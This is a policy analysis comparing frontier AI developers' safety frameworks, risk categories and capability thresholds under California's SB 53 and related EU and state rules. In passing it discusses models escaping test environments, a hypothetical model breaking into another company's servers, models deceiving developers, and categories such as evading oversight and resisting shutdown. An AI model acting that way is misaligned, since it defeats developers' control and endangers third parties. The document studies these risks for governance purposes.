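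Companies' published frameworks suggest that the summaries will also differ in scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies "in some cases" to models used internally, with respect to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Google distinguishes "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, from others. For misuse, it requires safeguards to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level only before external release. If each company's summaries follow its framework, Cal OES will receive summaries of different activities under the same legal requirement.

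The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. This protects companies' secrets and may encourage candor, but it also means that researchers can't check whether the summaries are consistent and that officials at other agencies may not see them.

### What the state does with the documents

The only real form SB 53 creates is for reporting incidents. Cal OES must set up a way to report critical safety incidents, and each report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. From 2027, Cal OES must also publish a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, so readers will be able to see that incidents have occurred but not compare companies' records.

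The attorney general must produce a similar anonymized report on disclosures by whistleblowers. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws, contains no provision directing an agency to compare frameworks, review transparency reports or collect either in one place. Companies publish both on their own websites.

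The act doesn't authorize any agency to prescribe a format for the frameworks or transparency reports. Officials can still read two frameworks side by side, and the attorney general may do so when deciding whether a company's promises are suspiciously weak. Cal OES can make regulations only to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's. It must also set up a mechanism for the internal-use summaries, which could presumably include a form with standard questions. It is unclear whether a developer would have to answer questions that the act doesn't mention.

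The legislature narrowed the act on purpose. After the veto of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the new bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Anthropic endorsed it partly because it left developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, and has argued that a federal law should avoid locking in technical approaches that may soon be outdated. Tests do go out of date quickly, so this is a good argument against prescribing them, but it is a much weaker argument against prescribing a table of contents or requiring every developer to list its thresholds and say which ones a model has reached. A company could fill in such a list whatever tests it used.

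### What developers have published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. The framework covers cyber offence, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sets capability tiers for these risks. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and says the policy may exceed or otherwise differ from the legal requirements.

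xAI dated its first framework for the act 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. That document declares that it complies with SB 53 and quotes the definition of catastrophic risk in full. The xAI framework of June 2026 doesn't mention the California act, so a reader can't tell from it whether the December framework still applies.

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It already had a published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The list covers voluntary policies, and SB 53 doesn't necessarily apply to every company on it.

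Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated on 17 April 2026, covers many of SB 53's ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, updates and some internal uses, but its sections on scope, governance and disclosure don't mention the act. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 8 April, along with a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark. Meta promised that these reports would contain risk assessments, evaluation results and the reasons for its release decisions. This is close to what the act requires in a transparency report, but the announcement doesn't mention the act either.

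SB 53 doesn't require a company to say which of its documents is its legal framework. Google and Meta may well be relying on the documents they published in April, but an outsider would have to infer this. This matters because the duties to comply with a framework and to justify changes to it don't apply to a purely voluntary policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

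### One company, two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for legal compliance and a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI says its voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds. A model could therefore fall under both documents or only the voluntary one.

There are good reasons to keep a company's voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires. A company can experiment in its voluntary policy and adopt stricter rules there than it would want a court to enforce. If every ambitious promise became a legal duty, companies would probably make fewer of them. The act's ban on misleading statements still covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company could violate the act by misrepresenting its voluntary policy, even though breaking that policy would not in itself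 be a violation.

Because the legal frameworks are separate from the voluntary policies, it is easy to compare the wrong documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company would like to do, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes what the company has bound itself to do, so any difference in strictness might come from the kind of document. It makes more sense to compare the two legal frameworks with each other, and then the two voluntary policies separately. Even then, a legal framework shows only the minimum that a company has committed to, and its actual practice may be stricter.

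OpenAI's framework serves two legal regimes. It is the company's statutory framework in California and, in the EU, the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the code of practice. The fuller version gives the AI Office details that California's attorney general would have to obtain in some other way.

OpenAI also treats the EU Model Report and SB 53's transparency report as the same document, although the legal requirements are quite different because a transparency report needs only summaries. If OpenAI wrote one text for both, Californians would get much more than SB 53 requires, at least before redactions. If it publishes a shorter version, readers won't be able to tell from the shared name that the two documents differ.

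Writing one framework for both regimes helps Californian readers find the same headings in different developers' documents. OpenAI's framework and xAI's of June 2026 both use the four risk categories that the EU code specifies. Companies that haven't signed the code have no obligation to follow this structure.

### Do New York and Illinois add a common format?

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text is nearly identical to SB 53's, so a company will probably be able to use much the same framework in both states, which saves work and makes its promises consistent across the country. The act adds no common format, so different companies' frameworks will be no easier to compare.

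Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. Audits could partly address the lack of verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized, because someone outside the company would check whether it kept its promises. Investors can compare two companies' audited accounts because accounting rules define revenue in much the same way for every firm, but an AI auditor who works from each company's own framework can confirm that Alder and Birch both kept their promises without learning which of them promised more. Auditors who worked for several developers would see where the frameworks differ, though confidentiality might prevent them from telling anyone.

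In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, credits the three states with moving the country towards a "common baseline". That description fits the duties, which increasingly resemble one another. However, CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that became law mirror existing industry practice. Under that practice each company designs its own framework, so these laws are unlikely to produce a shared one.

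A federal law might not change this. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework that would codify the three states' laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If Congress copied the states' disclosure rules unchanged, developers across the country would have to report on the same subjects, but each would still choose its own thresholds, tests and format.

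## Do the risk categories match?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all list chemical and biological weapons as a risk in their safety frameworks, but they agree less about other risks. The table gives each document's name for each category, alongside the categories in the EU code and SB 53. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two entries, one for the voluntary policy and one for the legal framework. The voluntary policies are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are based on METR's December 2025 survey. In April 2026, Google updated its framework and Meta announced a new one, so their current categories may differ.

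| Risk | EU code | SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | July 2025 | September 2025 | Voluntary: 3.4, July 2026. Legal: December 2025 | Voluntary: 2, April 2025. Legal: May 2026 | 3.0, as of December 2025 | As of December 2025 | As of December 2025 | As of December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CBRN | CBRN weapon | Voluntary: non-novel and novel chemical/biological weapons production. Legal: CBRN threats | Voluntary: Biological and Chemical. Legal: CBRN | CBRN | Chemical & Biological | CBRN weapons | CBRN Weapons Proliferation | CBRN |
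| Radiological and nuclear weapons | CBRN | CBRN weapon | Voluntary: not listed. Legal: CBRN threats | Voluntary: not listed. Legal: CBRN | CBRN | Not listed | CBRN weapons | CBRN Weapons Proliferation | CBRN |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Voluntary: not listed. Legal: cyber offense | Voluntary: Cybersecurity. Legal: cybersecurity | Cyber | Cybersecurity | Offensive Cyberoperations | Offensive Cyber Operations | Cyber offence |
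| Models escaping human control | Loss of control | Evading the control of developer or user | Voluntary: misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Legal: AI sabotage and loss of control | Voluntary: not listed. Legal: loss of control | Misalignment | Not listed | Advanced Autonomy | Not listed | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research | Loss of control | Not listed | Voluntary: automated R&D in key domains. Legal: not listed | Voluntary: AI Self-improvement. Legal: not listed | Machine Learning R&D | Not listed | Advanced Autonomy (including AI R&D) | Automated AI R&D | Not listed |
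| Manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Voluntary: not listed. Legal: harmful manipulation | Harmful Manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Harmful manipulation |

### How the EU and Californian definitions differ

Signatories of the EU code must assess harmful manipulation, but SB 53 has no equivalent category. If a foreign government used a model to run a personalised disinformation campaign that changed the result of an election, the campaign would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk as long as nobody died and no property was lost. The nearest overlap is fraud, because SB 53 counts theft by false pretense when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. A model that deceived people out of more than $1 billion this way in a single incident might fall under both regimes.

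Both the EU Code and SB 53 have a CBRN category, but the EU's covers accidents as well as attacks. It would include a case where a model's advice led a legitimate laboratory to release a dangerous pathogen by mistake. SB 53 covers expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon, and a pathogen that scientists keep for vaccine research isn't obviously a weapon.

SB 53 also sets a minimum size of harm, which is more than $1 billion for property damage, while the EU list sets none. If criminals used a model in 100 ransomware attacks that each caused $50 million of damage, the total would be $5 billion. Because each attack falls far below California's minimum, the risk would count there only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes "attack scaling" among its examples of cyber offence, so a signatory would have to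 consider the campaign as a whole.

Companies don't necessarily adopt either definition in their voluntary policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and says it isn't adopting a statutory meaning. The phrase can therefore refer to events of very different size in Anthropic's policy and in SB 53.

### A hacking test at seven companies

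Suppose each of the seven companies runs the same test on a new model, in which teams of moderately skilled hackers try to break into 20 practice networks. The teams get into 4 without the model and 11 with it. The hackers choose the targets and direct each step, while the model finds weaknesses and writes the code to exploit them.

In the EU code, the result belongs under cyber offence, because the definition covers help to human attackers and lists automated vulnerability discovery as an example. A company may decide that the rise from 4 to 11 isn't "significant", but it still has to include the result in its Model Report.

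Under SB 53, the result probably doesn't count, because people directed the attacks. It could have counted if the model had worked alone, so the same model could fall inside or outside California's definition depending on how testers use it.

A company that promises in its published framework to assess every kind of cyber offence would still have to run such tests, but it could argue that its transparency report needn't mention the result.

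Six of the seven companies have a heading for a cyber capability result in their main framework. OpenAI and Meta would put it under cybersecurity, Google DeepMind under cyber, Microsoft and Amazon under offensive cyber operations, and xAI under cyber offence. OpenAI used its heading in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. xAI's 2025 framework instead had a broad "malicious use" category that also included biological weapons.

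Anthropic's voluntary policy has four thresholds, and none of them concerns hacking. The company could discuss the result in one of its periodic Risk Reports, which must cover at least the four thresholds, but readers would have no threshold for interpreting it. The result fits more naturally in the separate legal framework, which Anthropic says covers cyber offense.

Someone who read only Anthropic's voluntary policy would wrongly conclude that the company doesn't track cyber risk. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) included offensive cyber operations among the four risks that it says the law should require developers to test for. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company pointed to its own model Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in major operating systems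 and browsers. Anthropic published three different lists of risks within seven months, each for a different purpose.

### Loss of control under several names

Now suppose that during a test, the model breaks out of the practice network and enters another company's servers, though nobody asked it to attack anything. This is plausible, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments in 2026.

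This could be evidence of hacking ability, of a model acting against its developer's wishes, or of both. Google DeepMind has a category for each. Amazon has only the cyber category, and Anthropic's voluntary policy has only a category for misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. An official who counted the cases reported under "cyber" would include Amazon's but miss Anthropic's.

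The EU's definition of loss of control is broad, and lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes. Companies divide this territory in different ways:

- **Anthropic and Google DeepMind** separate misalignment from the automation of research.
- **Microsoft** puts both under advanced autonomy.
- **OpenAI's voluntary policy** tracks AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that it put concealing capabilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and resisting shutdown into new "research" categories.
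- **Amazon** lists only automated AI research.
- **Meta's 2025 framework** has no heading for any of it.

These differences matter because a model can have one trait without the others. For example, a model that does the work of a research team might follow every instruction it receives, while a much weaker model might lie to its developers. Results on AI research automation therefore can't replace results on misalignment.

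Anthropic's research category also extends beyond loss of control. It covers AI that dramatically speeds up work in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, partly because rapid progress there could upset the global balance of power. That could happen even with an obedient model. SB 53 doesn't cover this risk, because faster research isn't one of the three kinds of conduct in its definition. The EU code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so a signatory would have to consider it, but might discuss it under loss of control or as a separate risk.

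Companies also change how they divide risks into categories over time. Anthropic (2026) explains that its earlier policy required a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because it had become difficult to rule out that the model had. The current policy gives misalignment its own threshold. This mostly separates two risks that Anthropic used to handle together, but a reader who compared only the headings of the old and new policies might think it had discovered a new one.

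### Why companies choose different risks

Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why companies include only some risks. The Forum is an industry body, and the report covers the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues that these frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- The model adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines.
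- The harm could be severe and widespread.
- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible, leaving little time to react.

On this view, ordinary risk management and companies' other policies can deal with the rest. OpenAI uses a similar test for its tracked categories, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The requirement that a risk be measurable helps explain why some risks linked to loss of control remain in its research categories, where testing methods are less mature.

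The fourth feature may explain much of the disagreement about manipulation. A campaign to change what people believe usually works gradually, and its effects are hard to separate from those of ordinary politics. The EU code also considers speed and irreversibility, but only as contributing characteristics. Its essential tests are whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Manipulation can pass those tests even if it is gradual.

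The Frontier Model Forum also points out that governments in different places generally acknowledge the risks these frameworks cover, whereas views of other AI risks may vary with culture. This is a sensible reason for companies that operate worldwide to start with bioweapons, but a weaker reason for a regulator to leave out manipulation, because a legislature can decide what its own public should be protected from.

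The Forum describes an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. But it claims only that each member's framework includes risks in two or more of them. Meta's framework covered the first two but not the third, so a company could be part of this consensus without addressing loss of control. The third domain also combines models that conflict with human intentions and models that automate AI research, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat separately.

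Companies that agree on a domain may still approach it differently. The Forum attributes this to their different "development and deployment contexts", without much detail. Its account of threat modelling, or working out how someone might use a model to cause harm, suggests another reason. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might contribute to it, or they can start with something a model can do and ask where it might lead. The first method tends to produce categories named after harms, such as "loss of control", and the second, categories named after abilities, such as "AI self-improvement". The Forum recommends combining the two, which would still allow many different lists.

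Companies also disagree about which existing tools to compare a model with, and the choice can determine whether a risk counts. According to the Forum, Meta considers whether a model enables outcomes that people couldn't achieve before, even with other frontier models. If a rival had already released a model that gives dangerous chemical advice, Meta could conclude that the same advice from its own model adds nothing new. SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't cover information from other foundation models, so Meta couldn't rely on the rival's release in California.

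These explanations are reasonable from the companies' point of view, and some of them apply to any honest attempt to prioritise. But they come from an organisation whose members wrote the frameworks, and the Forum's four features leave a company considerable freedom to decide that an inconvenient risk isn't credible enough yet.

### How much can a conversion table repair?

A regulator could make a table that maps every company's headings to one common list. This would work best for hacking, where the companies mostly use different names for the same subject. The main precaution is to use Anthropic's legal framework, not its voluntary policy, and compare it with the other companies' legal frameworks where they exist.

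Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies, like Meta's 2025 framework, have no nuclear or radiological category, although OpenAI studies these risks as a research category. An official could compare all the companies on chemical and biological weapons alone, provided that those with a combined CBRN heading report those results separately. If a company gives a single CBRN rating, the official has to ask which kind of weapon it reflects.

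Loss-of-control categories are harder to match. Suppose that Alder, one of the invented developers, gives its model a single rating of "high" for autonomy. Birch rates its own model "low" for misalignment and "high" for automated AI research. If the official takes the higher of Birch's two ratings, both models are rated "high". But Alder's rating might reflect a model that deceives its developers, while Birch's reflects a cooperative model that is very good at research. The official can't split Alder's rating into Birch's two categories without seeing the results behind it.

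A table that matches developers' risk categories can't compare developers on a risk that some of them don't list. Only Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI's legal framework list manipulation, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a manipulation threshold in the Google framework as exploratory. An official can't judge how persuasive Microsoft's models are from the absence of manipulation in its framework. The AI Office can expect a chapter on manipulation from every signatory that has to submit a full Model Report, whatever the company's public framework covers, but Californian officials can't, and neither can researchers who work only from published documents.

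The table also fails where a law divides a category that companies treat as one. Every company with a cyber heading could report a single result for hacking, but SB 53 separates attacks that people direct from attacks that a model carries out alone. An official can't tell from one combined score how much of the danger comes from each kind of attack. In the hacking test, the rise from 4 networks to 11 measures only what the model does for human teams. The company would have to run a second test, with the model working alone, to measure the kind of attack that California defines separately.

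The EU code does contain a more detailed common vocabulary. Its appendix on the sources of systemic risk lists 14 model capabilities, including evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research. The AI Office could sort the individual tests in each Model Report by these capabilities instead of by the companies' own headings. That would separate the results that Microsoft combines under "advanced autonomy", for example. The AI Office would have to do the sorting itself, because the list isn't exhaustive and companies don't have to organise their reports around it. Model Reports describe each test, which makes this possible, but a four-sentence summary in a Californian transparency report might give only a heading and a conclusion.

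## Do the thresholds mark the same level of danger?

Most developers have categories for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, so their thresholds are most likely to match there. The wordings below come from the voluntary policies of Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) and OpenAI (version 2, April 2025), and from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026).

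### Who could build a weapon with a model's help?

Anthropic has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and one for novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold. Google has a "critical capability level" and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked capability level".

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
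| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No baseline in the definition | Anthropic keeps up its existing "ASL-3" safeguards, such as filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | ASL-3 safeguards or stronger, covering more kinds of use |
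| OpenAI High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a regulated or novel one without human help | No baseline in the definition | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
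| Google tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Proportionate assessment and safeguards |
| Google critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | Tighter security, and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before external release |

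Each company's two levels are clearly ordered. The closest match across companies is between CB-1 and OpenAI's High, which both concern people with some scientific training and weapons that already exist. OpenAI's level is probably a little easier to reach, because a model only has to help someone create the threat, while CB-1 also includes deploying it. A model that helped with production but was useless for the later stages could reach High without reaching CB-1.

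OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 are harder to put in order. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen with laboratory equipment and no human help would be Critical, even if it couldn't design anything new. It might not reach CB-2, which requires the model to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that reached CB-2 would probably be Critical as well, since a team of recent PhDs that designed a new pathogen with its help would count as experts. A model would therefore probably reach Critical first, even though OpenAI's response to Critical is more drastic. OpenAI would stop development, while Anthropic would respond to CB-2 by extending its existing safeguards to more uses.

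Google's wording describes attackers by their resources and danger by expected harm, and it mentions neither skill nor novelty. A model could therefore reach the critical level by helping many people a little or a few people a lot. An official can't place this level above or below CB-1 or High without knowing the "reference scenarios" in Google's definition.

The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), found more agreement than this. It compared the biological thresholds of its six member companies and described most of them as slight variations on one question, whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. All six companies do ask some version of that question, whereas they agree less on loss of control. But each company qualifies the help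 with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about what the word means, and that this may make it hard to establish benchmarks that are comparable across companies.

The baseline for measuring a model's effect can matter as much as the adjective in the threshold. Suppose 100 volunteers with science degrees attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. With the tools of 2021, 5 succeed. With models that anyone can already download, 20 succeed, and with Alder's new model, 25 do. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so by its method the new model adds 20 successes. Microsoft compares a model with currently available tools, including downloadable models, so by its method the new model adds 5.

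A fixed-year baseline gives every model the same point of comparison, but the Frontier Model Forum doubts that it can stay useful for long as the world changes. A moving baseline shows what each new model adds, but the Forum warned in its later report on thresholds that such a baseline allows "risk creep". If ten successive models each added 5 successes in 100, and no company regarded that increase as significant, the success rate would rise from 5 to 55 in 100 without any model crossing a threshold.

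### How many companies have reached the second-highest biological level?

A regulator might ask whether the thresholds mark the same level of danger to find out how far a dangerous ability has spread. Suppose five companies have identical models. Each model enables someone with a science degree to make and deploy a known biological weapon that could kill thousands, but does not help experts develop new ones.

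- **Anthropic** would report CB-1, the lower of its two levels.
- **OpenAI** would report High, also the lower of two.
- **Microsoft**, under the thresholds that the Forum recorded in May 2025, would report High, the middle of three levels (the Forum left out any "low" ones).
- **Amazon**, according to the same survey, had one threshold, for a model that enables a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Its model would be at the highest level, and there is no second-highest.
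- **Google** would probably report its critical level, the higher of two.

An official who counted only the companies at their second-highest level would get three. Including companies above that level would give four, or five if Amazon's single threshold qualifies. All five models are equally dangerous, but none of these counts would show that.

The names of the levels are also an unreliable guide to how dangerous a model is. Microsoft's High level includes a model that gives an expert meaningful help with a novel weapon. OpenAI would call that model Critical if the weapon were dangerous enough. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, and OpenAI might call that model High.

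The count can also change without a model changing. The EU code requires signatories to always have a tier above the one their model has reached, so Amazon would have to add a level once its model crossed the company's only threshold. That model would then be at the second-highest level, and the official's count would go up by one.

An official would do better to ask about a specific ability, for example, "How many companies have a model that can help a science graduate make a known pathogen?" A company's level would help answer this, but the official would also need the company's definition of that level and some of the evidence.

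### When does AI research count as automated?

Anthropic has one threshold for automated AI research, and a company's models can cross it in two ways. The first is that they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, for which these conditions must hold:

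- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would be likely to accelerate further.

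In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' gain in one, or about 81-fold (9 × 9).

OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

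Google also has two levels. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. It reaches the "automation" level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

These definitions lead to different verdicts on the same model. Consider three invented ones:

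- **Model A** can't replace researchers, but it has made progress 2.5 times as fast for a year, and the pace is still rising.
- **Model B** can do everything the researchers do, at four times their cost. The company has only just finished it, so progress hasn't changed yet.
- **Model C** is as useful to each researcher as a skilled assistant, but computing power is growing more slowly than before, so overall progress continues at its old rate.

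| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| OpenAI High | Probably crossed | Probably crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI Critical | Not crossed | Not crossed, unless it is also superhuman | Not crossed |
| Google acceleration | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Google automation | Not crossed | Probably not crossed | Not crossed |

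Model C is a plausible case, and Anthropic revised its threshold in July 2026 partly to settle it. Anthropic explained that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Model C would already have met OpenAI's High threshold, because that threshold measures the help researchers get, not the speed of the whole field.

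Judged only by acceleration, Anthropic's twofold threshold would be reached before OpenAI's fivefold Critical threshold. In Anthropic's example, three months of normal progress would be a gain of about 1.7 times. The gain would be 3 times at twice the normal rate and nearly 16 times at five times the rate. OpenAI doesn't measure progress this way, so the conversion is only rough.

Google's and Anthropic's thresholds also refer to their own staff. The same model could cross such a threshold at one company but not at another, because the first had fewer researchers to replace or gave them simpler work.

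### Levels that record caution

Companies sometimes assign a level because their tests could not rule it out. For this reason, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as High in biology when it released the system in July 2025. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. The system cards for both call these classifications precautionary, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold.

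This is a sensible way to act when the evidence is unclear, because the alternative is to wait for proof while the public uses a model without the stronger safeguards. But an official learns less about a model from a level that the company assigned as a precaution than from one based on test results, and a list of levels doesn't show which is which. OpenAI's framework doesn't have a separate finding for precautionary cases either. It lists three possible outcomes of the internal safety group's review: the model has crossed the threshold, it hasn't, or the company needs to study it further.

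Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each test a new model and conclude that there is a 30% chance it could help a novice make a weapon. Alder treats a model as High when the chance exceeds 10%, and Birch only when it exceeds 50%. Only Alder reports High, so its model looks more dangerous, even though the only difference is that Alder is more careful. A regulator who responded by examining Alder more closely would give other companies a reason to wait for proof before reporting High.

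Some thresholds are defined partly by uncertainty. Google has a tracked level for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight, and a model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so saying that a model has reached Google's level is a weaker claim than saying that it has reached one of OpenAI's. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy also put the burden of proof on the company by requiring it to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from its thresholds.

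Precaution also makes trends harder to date. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra*: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." The finding changed because OpenAI had gathered more evidence and run more tests. An official who dated OpenAI's first model with critical cyber capabilities to September would be recording when OpenAI became confident of them, though Astra probably already had them in August.

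OpenAI announced both stages, which made them easy to follow. If a company assigned High as a precaution in March and confirmed it with better tests in September, it would report the same level in both months, even though it knew much more about the model by then.

### Old names with new meanings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all changed what their levels mean.

| Level | Earlier meaning | Later meaning |
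|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, help for non-experts | CBRN-3 (2025): significant help in obtaining, producing *or* deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with online resources of 2023 | CB-1 (2026): creating or obtaining *and* deploying, chemical and biological weapons only, no stated baseline |
| Anthropic, help for strong teams | CBRN-4 (2025): substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes | CB-2 (since May 2026): stands in for a world-leading specialist |
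| Anthropic, AI research | Two levels (2025): full automation of entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration | One level (2026): replacement of all researchers, or doubled progress |
| OpenAI, High | Before April 2025: above the "medium" risk that OpenAI would release | Since April 2025: a capability that OpenAI may release with sufficient safeguards |
| Google, help with CBRN weapons | 2025: significant help for a low-resourced actor, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | 2026: help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale, plus a lower tracked level |

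The change to OpenAI's High is the easiest to misread. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI can release a High model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Part of the difference is that High used to be a level of risk and is now a level of ability before safeguards. OpenAI also dropped "low" and "medium", saying they had played no practical part in its work. A chart covering 2024 to 2026 could show OpenAI going from "medium" to "High" when part of the rise came from the new scale.

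Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's first version set out the safeguards needed at each level, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The last version before the rewrite still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

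The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. An Anthropic model that reached a threshold in 2025 could therefore be subject to quite different promises from one that reached a similar threshold in 2026.

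Smaller edits can also change a threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that until May 2026 the CB-2 threshold focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, though in its own changelog Anthropic writes that the update "revises" the threshold. Either way, a model that greatly helped an expert team but couldn't replace its best specialist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

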